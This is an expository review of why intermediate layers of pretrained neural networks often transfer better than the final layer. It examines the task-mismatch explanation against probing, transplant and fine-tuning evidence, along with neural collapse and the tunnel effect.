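# Does a mismatch between pretraining and downstream tasks explain why intermediate layers transfer better?

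## What is claimed, and how transfer from a layer is measured

A neural network computes its output in a series of layers. Each layer turns one vector of numbers into another, and the vector it produces for a given input is its *representation* of that input. Training adjusts the weights inside the layers to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the network performs some task. Because training a large network takes a lot of data and computing, practitioners usually do it once, on a *pretraining task* with plentiful data, and then reuse the network for a *downstream task*, the one they care about. For example, a network trained to sort photographs into a thousand categories might then be used to classify land use in satellite images.

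The way to reuse a pretrained network with the least compute is to leave it unchanged and train a small new model on the representation at one layer. An earlier layer often works better for this than the last, even though all the computation leads up to the last one. In language models, *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that some intermediate layer outperformed the last one on nearly every task. *Guillotine Regularization* (Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) reported differences of up to about 30 percentage points in image networks that learn without labels.

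The usual explanation, the *misalignment account*, is that the last layers have become fitted to the pretraining task, which differs from the downstream task. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) gave an early experimental version. It started from the observation that the first layer of an image network nearly always learns detectors for edges and blobs of colour, whatever the task, while each output of a classifier's last layer stands for one particular class. Features must therefore pass from general to specific somewhere in between. More recently, *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) applied the explanation to Gemma 4 and PE-AV, two recent models that process video. On this account, the best layer for classification may come earlier because neither generating output nor matching video to sound and text directly trains an averaged video representation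 for classification.

### Self-supervised learning and the projector

In *self-supervised learning* the pretraining task comes from the data itself, with no human labels. A standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each photograph in a batch of $N$ by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The two copies form a *positive pair*. A large network, the *backbone*, maps each copy to a representation $h$ of 2,048 numbers, and a small network on top of it, the *projector*, maps $h$ to a shorter vector $z$. The loss for a positive pair $(i,j)$ is

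$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)/\tau)},$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates near from far. The loss is low when $z_i$ lies closer to its partner than to the other $2(N-1)$ copies in the batch. After training, the user throws the projector away and works with $h$.

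The pretraining task amounts to recognising which two distorted pictures came from the same photograph, while the downstream task is usually to name what the photograph shows. The two tasks can use the same photographs, but the model has to predict different things.

### Cutting a network at layer t

Bordes and colleagues brought the discarding of the projector and the older habit of reading intermediate layers under one definition. Take a network of $L$ layers, with input $H_0 = X$ and representations $H_\ell = f^{(\ell)}(H_{\ell-1})$. Choose a layer $t < L$. Layers 1 to $t$ form a lower part $f_\theta^{1:t}$ with weights $\theta$, and layers $t+1$ to $L$ an upper part $f_\phi^{t+1:L}$ with weights $\phi$. Pretraining fits both parts together:

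$$\hat\theta,\hat\phi = \arg\min_{\theta,\phi}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{source}}\big(f_\phi^{t+1:L}(f_\theta^{1:t}(X^{\text{source}})),\,Y^{\text{source}}\big).$$

In self-supervised learning the labels $Y^{\text{source}}$ are absent. The user then discards the upper part, keeps $\hat\theta$ fixed, and trains a new, usually linear, layer $s_w$ on the downstream data:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w}\ \mathcal{L}^{\text{target}}\big(s_w(f_{\hat\theta}^{1:t}(X^{\text{target}})),\,Y^{\text{target}}\big).$$

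A "layer" here may be a whole block with shortcuts inside it. In a transformer, each block reads from a running sum, the *residual stream*, and adds its result back. $H_\ell$ is usually the value of that sum after block $\ell$, but Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, tracked eight points inside every block.

Bordes and colleagues named the removal of the upper layers "guillotine regularization", regularization being the general term for measures that help a model do well on new data. They wanted a name for it because practitioners tended to confuse it with adding a projector. Adding a projector changes the architecture before training, and so changes the weights the backbone learns, whereas removing layers happens after training and leaves the remaining weights unchanged. An experimenter can therefore compare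 every choice of $t$ on a single pretrained network.

Training with a projector and removing it afterwards have separate benefits. In SimCLR, Chen and colleagues found that training with a nonlinear projector beat training without one by more than ten points, and that in the network trained with the projector, $h$ beat $z$ by more than ten points. The misalignment account applies directly to the advantage of $h$ over $z$, but it needs further argument to explain why training with a projector improves the backbone. The best place to cut the network can also be inside the projector rather than where it begins.

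### Three meanings of "transfers better"

Yosinski and colleagues measured transfer by freezing a network's lower layers and retraining the layers above them. They split the thousand classes of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, into random halves A and B and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first $n$ layers of the A network, froze them, randomly initialized the remaining layers and trained those on B. They counted layer $n$ as general if the resulting network classified B as well as a network trained entirely on B. As a control, they repeated this with layers copied from the B network.

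A *linear probe* is a linear classifier or regressor trained on a frozen representation. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) uses a probe that computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, where $h_k$ is the output of layer $k$ and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's only trainable weights. No gradient flows from the probe into the network. Fitting the probe is a convex problem, so it has no poor local minima.

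In *fine-tuning*, the pretrained weights are only a starting point. The user attaches a new output layer and trains everything on the downstream task.

These procedures can rank the same layers differently for reasons that have little to do with the pretraining task. Probing gives every layer the same small reader, whereas Yosinski's procedure retrains all the layers above the cut, which means six layers for a cut at layer 2 but only one for a cut at layer 7. An early layer that holds the right information in a form the small reader can't use will therefore fail a probe but pass the retraining test. The published results fit this, although they come from different networks. Yosinski and colleagues found that their first two layers transferred almost perfectly, while Alain and Bengio's probes on the first few blocks of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, misclassified roughly nine in ten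 ImageNet images.

Fine-tuning can adapt late layers that are poorly suited to the downstream task. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained an encoder and decoder to fill in the hidden parts of images, then discarded the decoder. Lengthening the decoder from one block to eight raised the encoder's probe accuracy on ImageNet from 65.5% to 73.5%, but raised its accuracy after fine-tuning only from 84.8% to 84.9%. They suggest that the last layers before the output specialise in reconstruction, and that with a long decoder this specialisation happens in the decoder instead of the encoder. Decoder length then matters little after fine-tuning because the encoder's last layers can adapt to the new task.

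Probing and fine-tuning also differ in what they transfer. *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (Tamkin, Singh and colleagues, 2020) describes probing as a test of how well representations transfer, and fine-tuning as a test of how well weights transfer. They randomised the weights of all BERT layers above the $k$th, then fine-tuned the whole network. Probes on the first six layers scored near chance on all three of their tasks, but keeping only those layers' pretrained weights gave large gains after fine-tuning. When they cut the downstream data to 500 examples, the fine-tuning curves moved closer to the probing curves, perhaps because a network can change only a little on so few examples before it overfits.

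In self-supervised networks, too, the best cut depends on the number of labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, used a three-layer projector. They got their best results on 1% or 10% of the ImageNet labels by fine-tuning from the first projector layer, but started from the backbone output when they used all the labels. The cut can matter even with fine-tuning. In networks that encode molecules, *Superior Molecular Representations from Intermediate Encoder Layers* (2025) found that cutting the network at an intermediate layer and fine-tuning the layers up to it beat fine-tuning the full depth, by a wide margin on some tasks and by 2% or less on others.

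### What a probe measures

Probes supply most of the evidence on self-supervised networks, and it is easy to misread them as measuring how much information a layer contains. They cannot be doing that. Each layer computes its representation from the one before and from nothing else, so by a theorem called the data processing inequality, the mutual information between the label $Y$ and the representation can never grow with depth:

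$$I(Y;H_{\ell+1}) \le I(Y;H_\ell).$$

Probe accuracy measures how usable a layer's information is, rather than how much the layer contains. In ordinary classifiers, accuracy rises from layer to layer, even though the amount of information cannot increase. Alain and Bengio illustrated the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw file contents. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph helps a person decide quickly whether to run.

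Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this intuition into a definition. Fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of predictors that the reader is able to use. Write $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid H_\ell)$ for the lowest expected log loss that any member of the family achieves when given the representation, and $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing)$ for the lowest without it. The usable information is the difference,

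$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(H_\ell \to Y) = \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - \mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid H_\ell).$$

Computation can increase this quantity. For example, decrypting a message lets an ordinary reader learn much more about the sender's plans, even though it doesn't increase the mutual information between the message and those plans. When $\mathcal{V}$ is the family of linear classifiers, the log loss of a well-fitted probe on new data estimates $\mathcal{H}_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid H_\ell)$.

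Probe accuracy may therefore fall between layer $t$ and layer $L$ because the later layers destroyed information, or because they rearranged it so that a linear map can no longer recover it. That earlier layers "contain more information" does not on its own explain why they transfer better, because they contain at least as much information as later layers in every network, including those whose last layer transfers best.

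*Probing Classifiers*, a review by Belinkov (2021), raises other cautions. Probes extract a fair amount of information even from networks with random weights, so experimenters should report that baseline. A flexible probe may learn or memorise the task itself instead of reading what the network already represents; linear probes are less prone to this. A successful probe also does not show that the network uses the property for its own predictions. This matters for explaining a network's behaviour but matters little for transfer, which only requires that the property can be read.

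### The account as an argument

Spelled out, the misalignment account has three premises:

1. The late layers fit the pretraining task more closely than the earlier ones do.
2. This fit costs something that the downstream task needs.
3. Earlier layers still have it, in a form that a simple reader can use.

There is reason to expect the last layer to fit the pretraining task closely, because the loss acts on it directly, while any structure the loss produces in earlier layers is a by-product. But features that suit the pretraining task perfectly might also suit the downstream task, so the mismatch account must explain why a close fit would harm transfer. SimCLR provides a possible explanation. Its loss rewards $z$ for ignoring changes of colour, and Chen and colleagues conjectured that the projector therefore removes information about colour and orientation, which a downstream task may need.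 The data processing inequality guarantees that the earlier layers have this information, but not that a linear probe can extract it, so the account still needs evidence that a probe can.

One prediction is that the last layer should transfer best when the pretraining and downstream tasks coincide. Fine-tuning is one way to make them coincide, and Odonnat and colleagues probed a vision network before and after it. Where the downstream images differed strongly from the pretraining images, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer before fine-tuning and rose through to the last layer afterward.

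If the mismatch explanation is right, the best layer within a single frozen network should vary with the downstream task, because tasks need different information, some of which the late layers may have lost. Such variation is limited evidence for the explanation, because tasks also differ in how much processing they require. A task that depends on simple visual properties might transfer best from an early layer in any network.

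For self-supervised networks, the natural measure of the difference in transfer is the *backbone–projector gap*, the probe accuracy at the backbone output minus the probe accuracy at the projector output. The most telling prediction of the misalignment explanation is that this gap should shrink and, in the limit, reverse sign as the pretraining task gets closer to the downstream task. Bordes and colleagues tested this by changing which images count as a positive pair.

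Testing the mismatch explanation requires judging how well two tasks match before looking at which layer transfers best. If we infer a mismatch from the last layer's poor transfer and then use the mismatch to explain it, no result could contradict the explanation.

### Kinds of misalignment

"Mismatch" can refer to different situations. In a *mismatch in what is predicted*, the inputs stay the same but the target changes. In a clean example, Bordes and colleagues trained a network on computer-rendered scenes to predict how an object is rotated, then probed it for the position of the lamp. Another example is self-supervised pretraining on ImageNet followed by classification of ImageNet.

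In a *distribution shift*, the target stays the same and the inputs change, as when a classifier trained on clear photographs is tested on blurred ones. Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by layer, module by module*, called shift between pretraining and downstream data the primary cause of the decline in the deeper layers of vision transformers. Bordes and colleagues, and later Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, fitted probes to clean images and scored them on corrupted ones. In those tests, the probe's training and test data also differ, so a layer can score worse because its probe generalises badly rather than because the layer is fitted to pretraining.

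Most practical transfer changes both the task and the input data. Going from ImageNet to satellite pictures, for example, brings new classes and new kinds of image, so we cannot tell from a result on such a dataset alone which change made the last layer transfer worse.

Bordes and colleagues also list a badly optimised network, such as one that has overfitted its pretraining data, as a source of misalignment. This makes the term too broad, because the weights may be poor even when the two tasks are identical, and almost any weakness of the last layer would then count as misalignment. Poor optimisation is better treated as a competing explanation.

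### The rival explanations

Several other explanations have been proposed. *Co-adaptation*, which Yosinski and colleagues found using control networks, means that neighbouring layers have learned to work together in a way that retraining cannot recover once the network is split between them and the lower layers are frozen. *Neural collapse* is the shrinking of each class to a single point in the last layers of a trained classifier, which removes differences within the class. It overlaps with misalignment, since the classes are those of the pretraining task. *Dimensional collapse* confines the representations to a few directions of the available space, which *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026) links to limited transfer. On a *training-stability* view, the projector protects the layers before it from a badly behaved loss. *Layer by Layer* proposes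 that middle layers strike a *balance*, because they have already discarded low-level noise but have not yet compressed away useful information, whatever the pretraining task was.

Part of the last layer's deficit may also come from the *readout*, the rule that combines a layer's many vectors into one for the probe. Fu, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Layer-Readout Interfaces in EEG Foundation Models*, tested this on five networks pretrained on recordings of brain activity, with three tasks each. Replacing plain averaging with a better-chosen summary improved the last layer's results in all 15 network-task combinations. Moving to another layer while keeping that summary improved results further in 12 of them.

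## Transplanting and probing the layers of supervised networks

Computer-vision researchers began reusing hidden layers soon after the image classifier AlexNet won the annual ImageNet competition in 2012. AlexNet has eight layers. The first five are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The last three are fully connected, so every unit receives every output of the layer below. Layer 8 gives one score for each of the thousand ImageNet classes, so layer 7 is the last hidden layer.

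### Which layer to read

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained a copy of AlexNet, froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its late hidden layers. On Caltech-101, which has pictures of about a hundred kinds of object, their best classifier reached 86.9% accuracy from layer 6 and 85.5% from layer 7. Layer 5 did substantially worse. They did not test earlier layers because they thought those layers were unlikely to carry more semantic information.

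In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested a modified AlexNet starting from its first layer. On Caltech-101, accuracy rose from 44.8% at layer 1 to 86.2% at layer 5, then stayed about level, at 85.5% for layer 7. On the larger Caltech-256, it rose from 24.6% at layer 1 to 65.6% at layer 5 and 71.7% at layer 7. For naming everyday objects, the late hidden layers were therefore the best or close to it, and the early ones were far behind. Any earlier layer that did better than the last was only one or two layers from the end.

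Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, used the AlexNet architecture for detection, where the system must both locate and name the objects in a scene. These are their scores on the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark (mean average precision, in percent):

| Layer read | Network frozen after ImageNet | Network fine-tuned for detection |
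|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| 6 | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| 7 | 44.7 | 54.2 |

Layer 6 beat layer 7 in the frozen network, but layer 7 was best after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added 9.5 points at layer 7 and only 3.1 at layer 5, which suggested to the researchers that layer 5 was already general. The pattern fits the misalignment account, because the layer that gained the most from training on the new task was the one nearest the pretraining loss.

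Azizpour, Razavian and colleagues (2014), in *Factors of Transferability for a Generic ConvNet Representation*, kept the network fixed and varied the downstream task. They ranked the tasks by similarity to ImageNet classification, using criteria that did not depend on which layer worked best. Object and scene classification ranked as most similar, and retrieval, which means finding other pictures of the same building or sculpture, ranked as least similar. The best layer was generally earlier for less similar tasks. Layer 8 worked best for PASCAL VOC classification, whose classes are also ImageNet classes, layer 7 for object attributes and indoor scenes, and layer 6 for the tasks less similar to ImageNet classification than these.

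The misalignment account predicts this trend, but two details weaken this evidence. First, they trained a linear classifier for classification but compared representations directly by distance for retrieval, so the tasks most distant from pretraining were also evaluated differently. Second, they describe the classes in a dataset of cat and dog breeds as ImageNet classes too, yet layer 8 did not perform best on that dataset. The trend also stops at layer 6, since results in a simplified retrieval test dropped drastically from layer 6 to layer 5.

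How well layer 6 transfers to a task depends heavily on what the network was pretrained on. When Azizpour and colleagues pretrained on Places, a collection of labelled scenes, instead of ImageNet, accuracy using layer 6 features rose from 64.9% to 69.3% on indoor scenes and fell from 78.4% to 49.9% on cat and dog breeds. However, stopping ImageNet training early did not make layer 6 transfer better, which it should have done if every gain in fit to the pretraining task made the features worse for other tasks.

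### Transplants with a same-task control

These comparisons show which layer works best without showing why. Yosinski and colleagues designed their experiment to separate two possible causes. Each of their random halves of ImageNet, A and B, had 500 classes and about 645,000 images. A network trained on B from the start, the *base*, reached 62.5% accuracy. For every $n$ from 1 to 7 they then built two more networks for task B, each with $n$ frozen layers below and retrained layers above:

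- In the *transplant*, $AnB$, the frozen layers come from the A network.
- In the *control*, $BnB$, they come from the B network.

The control loses accuracy only if cutting and retraining does damage on its own, since its frozen layers come from the very task it has to perform. The transplant's total loss therefore splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(B)-\mathrm{acc}(AnB)}_{\text{total loss}} = \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(B)-\mathrm{acc}(BnB)}_{\text{broken co-adaptation}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{acc}(BnB)-\mathrm{acc}(AnB)}_{\text{specialisation}}.$$

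The control matched the base at layers 1 and 2, lost accuracy at layers 3 to 6, most at 4 and 5, and nearly matched the base again by layers 6 and 7. Yosinski and colleagues attribute the dip to co-adaptation between neighbouring layers. If layer 4 is frozen and layer 5 restarts from random weights, gradient descent has to restore the fit between them without changing layer 4, and it fails. It succeeds near the output, where it has only one or two layers to relearn.

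The transplants also did almost perfectly at layers 1 and 2, but lost a little at layer 3 and more at layers 4 to 7. Comparison with the control shows that broken co-adaptation accounts for most of the loss at layers 3, 4 and 5, and specialisation for most of it at layers 6 and 7. The change from general to specific is thus spread over several layers, as Alain and Bengio noted when reviewing this work.

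The control directly tests the misalignment account because its pretraining and downstream tasks are the same. Layer 7 transfers with almost no loss of accuracy, and better than layers 4 and 5. When the frozen layers come from task A instead of task B, with everything else unchanged, transferring layer 7 lowers accuracy. A general defect in late layers would have lowered accuracy in both networks.

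Co-adaptation is a poor alternative explanation for the advantage of intermediate layers. It lowers performance when the network is cut in the middle but has little effect when the cut is near the end, so it makes intermediate layers look worse than their features are. It matters mainly because, without the control, the losses at layers 4 and 5 would look like evidence of specialisation.

### Man-made and natural classes

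Splitting ImageNet's classes in half at random produces two similar tasks. For example, 13 of the classes are cats, from tabby to cheetah, and each half contains six or seven of them. To make the tasks as different as possible, Yosinski and colleagues put 551 man-made classes in one set and 449 natural classes in the other. They sorted most classes using an existing hierarchy of word meanings and placed the remaining 68 by hand, including pizza (man-made) and volcano (natural).

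With all seven layers frozen, accuracy fell 25% below the base when the layers came from the dissimilar task, compared with 8% for the random halves. The gap between similar and dissimilar tasks widened as more layers were frozen. Layers from the dissimilar task still did better than layers with random weights, which gave accuracy close to chance from layer 3 on.

They compared these transplants with the base network, not with a same-task control. The figure for layer 7 is still informative, since co-adaptation barely lowered performance there in the random halves. However, a network trained only on man-made objects has both learned different labels and seen different images, so distribution shift and a mismatch in labels could each have produced part of the 25%.

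### With fine-tuning, late layers help

Authors often cite this experiment as evidence that early layers transfer and late ones do not. For instance, Fayek, Cavedon and Wu (2018), in *On the Transferability of Representations in Neural Networks Between Datasets and Tasks*, summarise it as showing that initial layers were more transferable than final ones. That summary fits the networks whose copied layers were frozen, but Yosinski and colleagues also repeated every transplant with the copied layers free to keep learning. These networks beat the base by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers were copied.

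The same-task control was fine-tuned for just as long and showed no such improvement, so longer training does not explain the gain. The transplants beat the control by 1.4% on average, and by 1.7% with five or more layers kept. Something learned from the other 500 classes survived 450,000 further training steps on a large dataset. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there are few runs for each layer, and the averages are more reliable than the differences between neighbouring cuts.

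In these networks, earlier layers therefore transfer better only while the copied layers stay frozen. The late layers were still useful as starting weights, despite their specialisation. Even with frozen layers, good performance at layer 2 shows only that the frozen part does no harm, since the retrained layers do most of the processing.

With few labelled images, the retrained layers could not learn features as useful as the pretrained ones. Zeiler and Fergus got 46.5% accuracy on Caltech-101 when they trained their network from scratch, and 86.5% when they kept seven pretrained layers and trained only a classifier on top.

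### Beyond halves of ImageNet

Fayek and colleagues ran a similar layer-by-layer test on tasks with less in common. They copied all the layers except the output, froze the first few and fine-tuned the rest from their pretrained weights. Their image tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs of common objects, and SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. They also transferred networks between recognising the sounds in speech and recognising the speaker's emotion.

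In the speech networks, transfer declined gradually with depth, and the pattern was similar in two different architectures. In the image networks, transfer between two tasks depended on its direction. Layers trained on either CIFAR set transferred better to the other tasks than layers trained on SVHN did, even though the SVHN network was trained on about 600,000 images and the CIFAR networks on 45,000 each. Misalignment therefore cannot be a simple distance, because a distance is the same in both directions. Plausibly, classifying animals and vehicles requires features that also help with digits, while reading digits requires few features that help with animals.

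This study had no same-task control, so some of the decline could come from co-adaptation. The risk is smaller than in Yosinski's design because the upper layers started from weights that had been trained together with those of the frozen layers.

The early end of the network is less universal than it looks. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Two Consensuses of Transferability in Deep Learning*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on twelve datasets and measured how far the weights of each layer moved. Their score for layer $l$ is

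$$T^{(l)} = \frac{D(\theta_r^{(l)},\theta_B^{(l)})}{D(\theta_A^{(l)},\theta_B^{(l)})},$$

where $\theta_r$ are random starting weights, $\theta_A$ the pretrained weights, $\theta_B$ the weights after fine-tuning, and $D$ the mean absolute difference. A high score means that pretraining left the layer close to where it needed to end up.

On nearly all the datasets, the score rose over the first layers and fell later. Past the first two blocks, it declined with depth on nine datasets but showed no clear trend on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of lung ultrasound images, whose fine visual patterns differ most from ImageNet's. The study concludes that the first layers are sensitive to the kind of image. This is compatible with Yosinski's near-perfect transfer from layer 1, because weights that change a good deal when fine-tuned can still work well when frozen. But it suggests that distribution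 shift can affect the first layers as well as the last, in which case reading from an earlier layer would not avoid it.

### Fit to the pretraining task and fit to a related one

The first premise of the misalignment account is that late layers fit the pretraining task more closely than earlier ones. Imani, Hu and White (2021), in *Representation Alignment in Neural Networks*, measured this fit directly. Put the representations of $n$ inputs in the rows of a matrix $\Phi$ and take its singular value decomposition, $\Phi = U\Sigma V^\top$. Each column $u_i$ of $U$ is a pattern across the $n$ inputs, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ gives the strength of that pattern in the representation. For a vector of labels $y$ and a threshold $\tau$, they define

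$$\mathrm{Alignment}(\Phi,y,\tau) = \sum_{i:\,\sigma_i\ge\tau}(u_i^\top y)^2.$$

"Alignment" here is between a representation and a set of labels, not between two tasks. It is high when the labels follow the strongest patterns in the representation, which lets a linear model learn them quickly. After $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\eta$, the squared error remaining along pattern $i$ is $(1-\eta\sigma_i^2)^{2t}(u_i^\top y)^2$, which shrinks fast if $\sigma_i$ is large. If the labels follow weak patterns instead, a linear model may still fit them, but it needs many steps and large weights, and it tends to generalise worse.

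In small networks trained on handwritten digits and on locating slices of CT scans, each layer fit the pretraining labels better than the one before. The order was reversed before training, so training produced this pattern.

Imani and colleagues tested how pretraining affects the fit to other tasks, using artificial functions of the form "if $X > 0.5$ then $Y$, else $Z$", with $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ drawn from six input variables. A related task used the same three variables as the pretraining task in a different order, and an unrelated task used the other three. In a network with one hidden layer, training raised the fit to both the pretraining task and the related one, but lowered the fit to the unrelated task below that of the raw inputs. In a network with three hidden layers, fit to the pretraining task increased with depth, but fit to the related task did not.

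The result supports the first premise well, but only partly supports the second, that this fit harms transfer. Performance on the related task did not improve with depth, which is weaker evidence than a decline would be, and the functions are tiny compared with any image task. Imani and colleagues also describe their finding as consistent with Yosinski's experiments "with fine-tuning", where they say late layers specialise in ways that hurt the new task, but that harm appeared in the frozen networks.

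They then applied the same split between man-made and natural classes to real images, with CIFAR-10 as the downstream data. Pretraining on the half of ImageNet more similar to the downstream classes gave a better fit in all of the last four hidden layers of an 18-layer ResNet, and the advantage was greatest near the output. This advantage persisted through fine-tuning. On the natural classes of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 94.6% after pretraining on natural classes and 90.5% after pretraining on man-made ones. On the man-made classes, it was 97.1% after pretraining on man-made classes and 95.7% after pretraining on natural ones.

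A severe enough mismatch can even make pretraining harmful after fine-tuning. Imani and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, trained it further on product photographs with random labels, and then fine-tuned it to recognise objects in webcam pictures. It reached 4.6% accuracy, against 92.5% without the random-label training. Random labels are an extreme case, but the result shows that pretrained layers don't always help after fine-tuning, despite the 1.6% gain Yosinski found.

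### The penultimate layer and the class scores

The layer closest to a classifier's output scores is the one just before them, the *penultimate* layer. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) compared the two in 16 ImageNet classifiers by fitting linear classifiers on each for 12 other image datasets. The penultimate layer gave higher accuracy for nearly all network-dataset pairs.

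This looks like a clean case of specialisation, since each score stands for one ImageNet class. But algebra alone predicts much of it. The scores are a linear function of the penultimate representation, $s = Wh + b$, so for any linear probe on the scores, with weights $V$ and offset $c$,

$$Vs + c = (VW)h + (Vb + c).$$

Every linear probe on $s$ is thus also a linear probe on $h$. With unlimited data and no penalty on large weights, the best probe on the penultimate layer does at least as well as the best probe on the scores, even if the downstream task is ImageNet itself. With limited data, a probe on the scores can do better because it has fewer and better-chosen directions to fit. That may be why layer 8 did best in Azizpour's test on PASCAL VOC, where the classes match. The argument does not apply to hidden layers separated by a nonlinear step.

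Muttenthaler and colleagues also asked which layer best matches human judgement. People had picked the odd one out of three pictures of different objects. The experimenters computed the cosine similarity between a network's representations of each pair of pictures, and took the picture outside the most similar pair as the network's choice. In networks trained with the standard classification loss, choices based on the class scores consistently matched people's choices more often than those based on the penultimate layer. In networks trained with other losses, the penultimate layer often gave the better match.

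The advantage of the scores depends on how similarity is read from the representations. The penultimate layer nearly always did better than the scores once the experimenters learned a linear transformation of each representation to predict the human choices. The penultimate layer thus contains the information needed to predict these judgements, but in the scores that information is already arranged so that plain distances reveal it. The best layer also depends on what people are asked. Muttenthaler and colleagues cite earlier work in which people judged how similar a distorted picture was to the original, and the intermediate layers of small networks matched their judgements best.

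### What these methods show about cause

A probe compares layers that differ in many ways. Layer 7 comes after more processing than layer 5, has a different number of units and is closer to the loss, so a difference in accuracy between them can't be attributed to any one of these differences. Azizpour and colleagues removed some of this ambiguity by changing the downstream task while keeping the network the same, but tasks also differ in how much processing they need.

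The stronger evidence comes from experiments that change the pretraining task while keeping the downstream task and the layer fixed. In both Yosinski's transplants and Imani's comparison of ImageNet halves, the choice of pretraining task matters most near the output. This is good evidence that task mismatch is part of the reason late layers transfer worse in supervised networks. It does not establish that mismatch is the whole reason, particularly in deeper classifiers, where the last layers may also compress the representation (the "tunnel effect"), or in the larger encoders of current probing surveys.

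Transplants also don't show whether layers 6 and 7 of the A network had discarded features that the B classes need, or had kept them in a form that the one or two retrained layers above could not use.

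## Compression in the last layers of supervised networks

Late layers could lose information needed to recognize new classes by erasing differences among images that share a label. A classifier trained to tell dogs from cats doesn't need to distinguish poodles from terriers, and its loss falls further if it maps all dogs close together and far from all cats. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, images of the same class have nearly identical last-layer features.

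Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, describe the full pattern. The representations of each class gather around the class mean, and the class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. The output weights for each class line up with its mean, so the network in effect assigns each image to the nearest class mean. For transfer, the shrinking of the classes matters most. The usual measure of it is

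$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{trace}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes, $\Sigma_W$ the covariance of representations around their class means, $\Sigma_B$ the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse. NC1 approaches zero as the classes shrink to points. Researchers first found collapse in the last hidden layer and later found it, to varying degrees, in several of the layers before it.

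### How collapse could harm transfer

Under complete collapse, a probe could use only the pretraining class that the network had assigned to each image, so at best it could map each pretraining class to one downstream label. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tried a similar strategy with the predictions of an ImageNet classifier. It scored 71.2% on a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet classes, and much lower on their other datasets. Complete collapse would therefore lower probe accuracy only a little when the two tasks share classes, but a lot when they don't.

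In real networks, collapse is only partial, so differences within a class remain as small variations around the class mean. Imani and colleagues showed that a linear model learns weak patterns like these slowly. Partial collapse can therefore lower probe accuracy even if it destroys no information.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, tracked compression across whole networks. They trained fully connected networks, VGGs (plain stacks of convolutional layers) and ResNets on images 32 pixels wide, then fitted probes for the pretraining task at each layer. In a 19-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers up to such a point the *extractor* and the remaining layers the *tunnel*.

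The tunnel adds little to accuracy on the pretraining task, but it changes the representation. In VGG-19, representations of images from the same class move closer together, and the class centres move apart. The numerical rank, which counts the directions in which the representations vary appreciably, falls to about ten, the number of classes. This resembles dimensional collapse in self-supervised training, except that the labels determine how many directions remain. The rank of the deeper layers fell within the first 75 training steps and stayed low, so compression does not require unusually long training.

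To measure transfer, Masarczyk and colleagues took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes of CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. In most of their experiments, the last layer before the tunnel gave the best accuracy, and accuracy fell along with the rank in later layers.

The tunnel was shorter when the network was pretrained on more classes. In a 34-layer ResNet, the extractor took up 20 layers after training on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 29 after training on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. The number of images mattered less. VGG-19 had a tunnel of the same length whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or on CINIC-10, which also has ten classes but several times as many images.

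The tunnel's length also depended on network depth. In the fully connected networks, the tunnel began at layer 4 regardless of the total number of layers, so every extra layer became part of it. The distance between the best layer and the last one can therefore grow even if neither task changes.

### One starting point for every downstream task

Masarczyk and colleagues found that the best layer did not change with the downstream task, although the misalignment account predicts that it should, and in Azizpour's comparison it did. They probed a single VGG-19, trained on CIFAR-10, on a range of other datasets, and accuracy began to fall around layer 7 on all of them. Changing how many CIFAR-100 classes the probe had to distinguish made no difference either. They concluded that the tunnel is a characteristic of the model rather than an artefact of a particular dataset.

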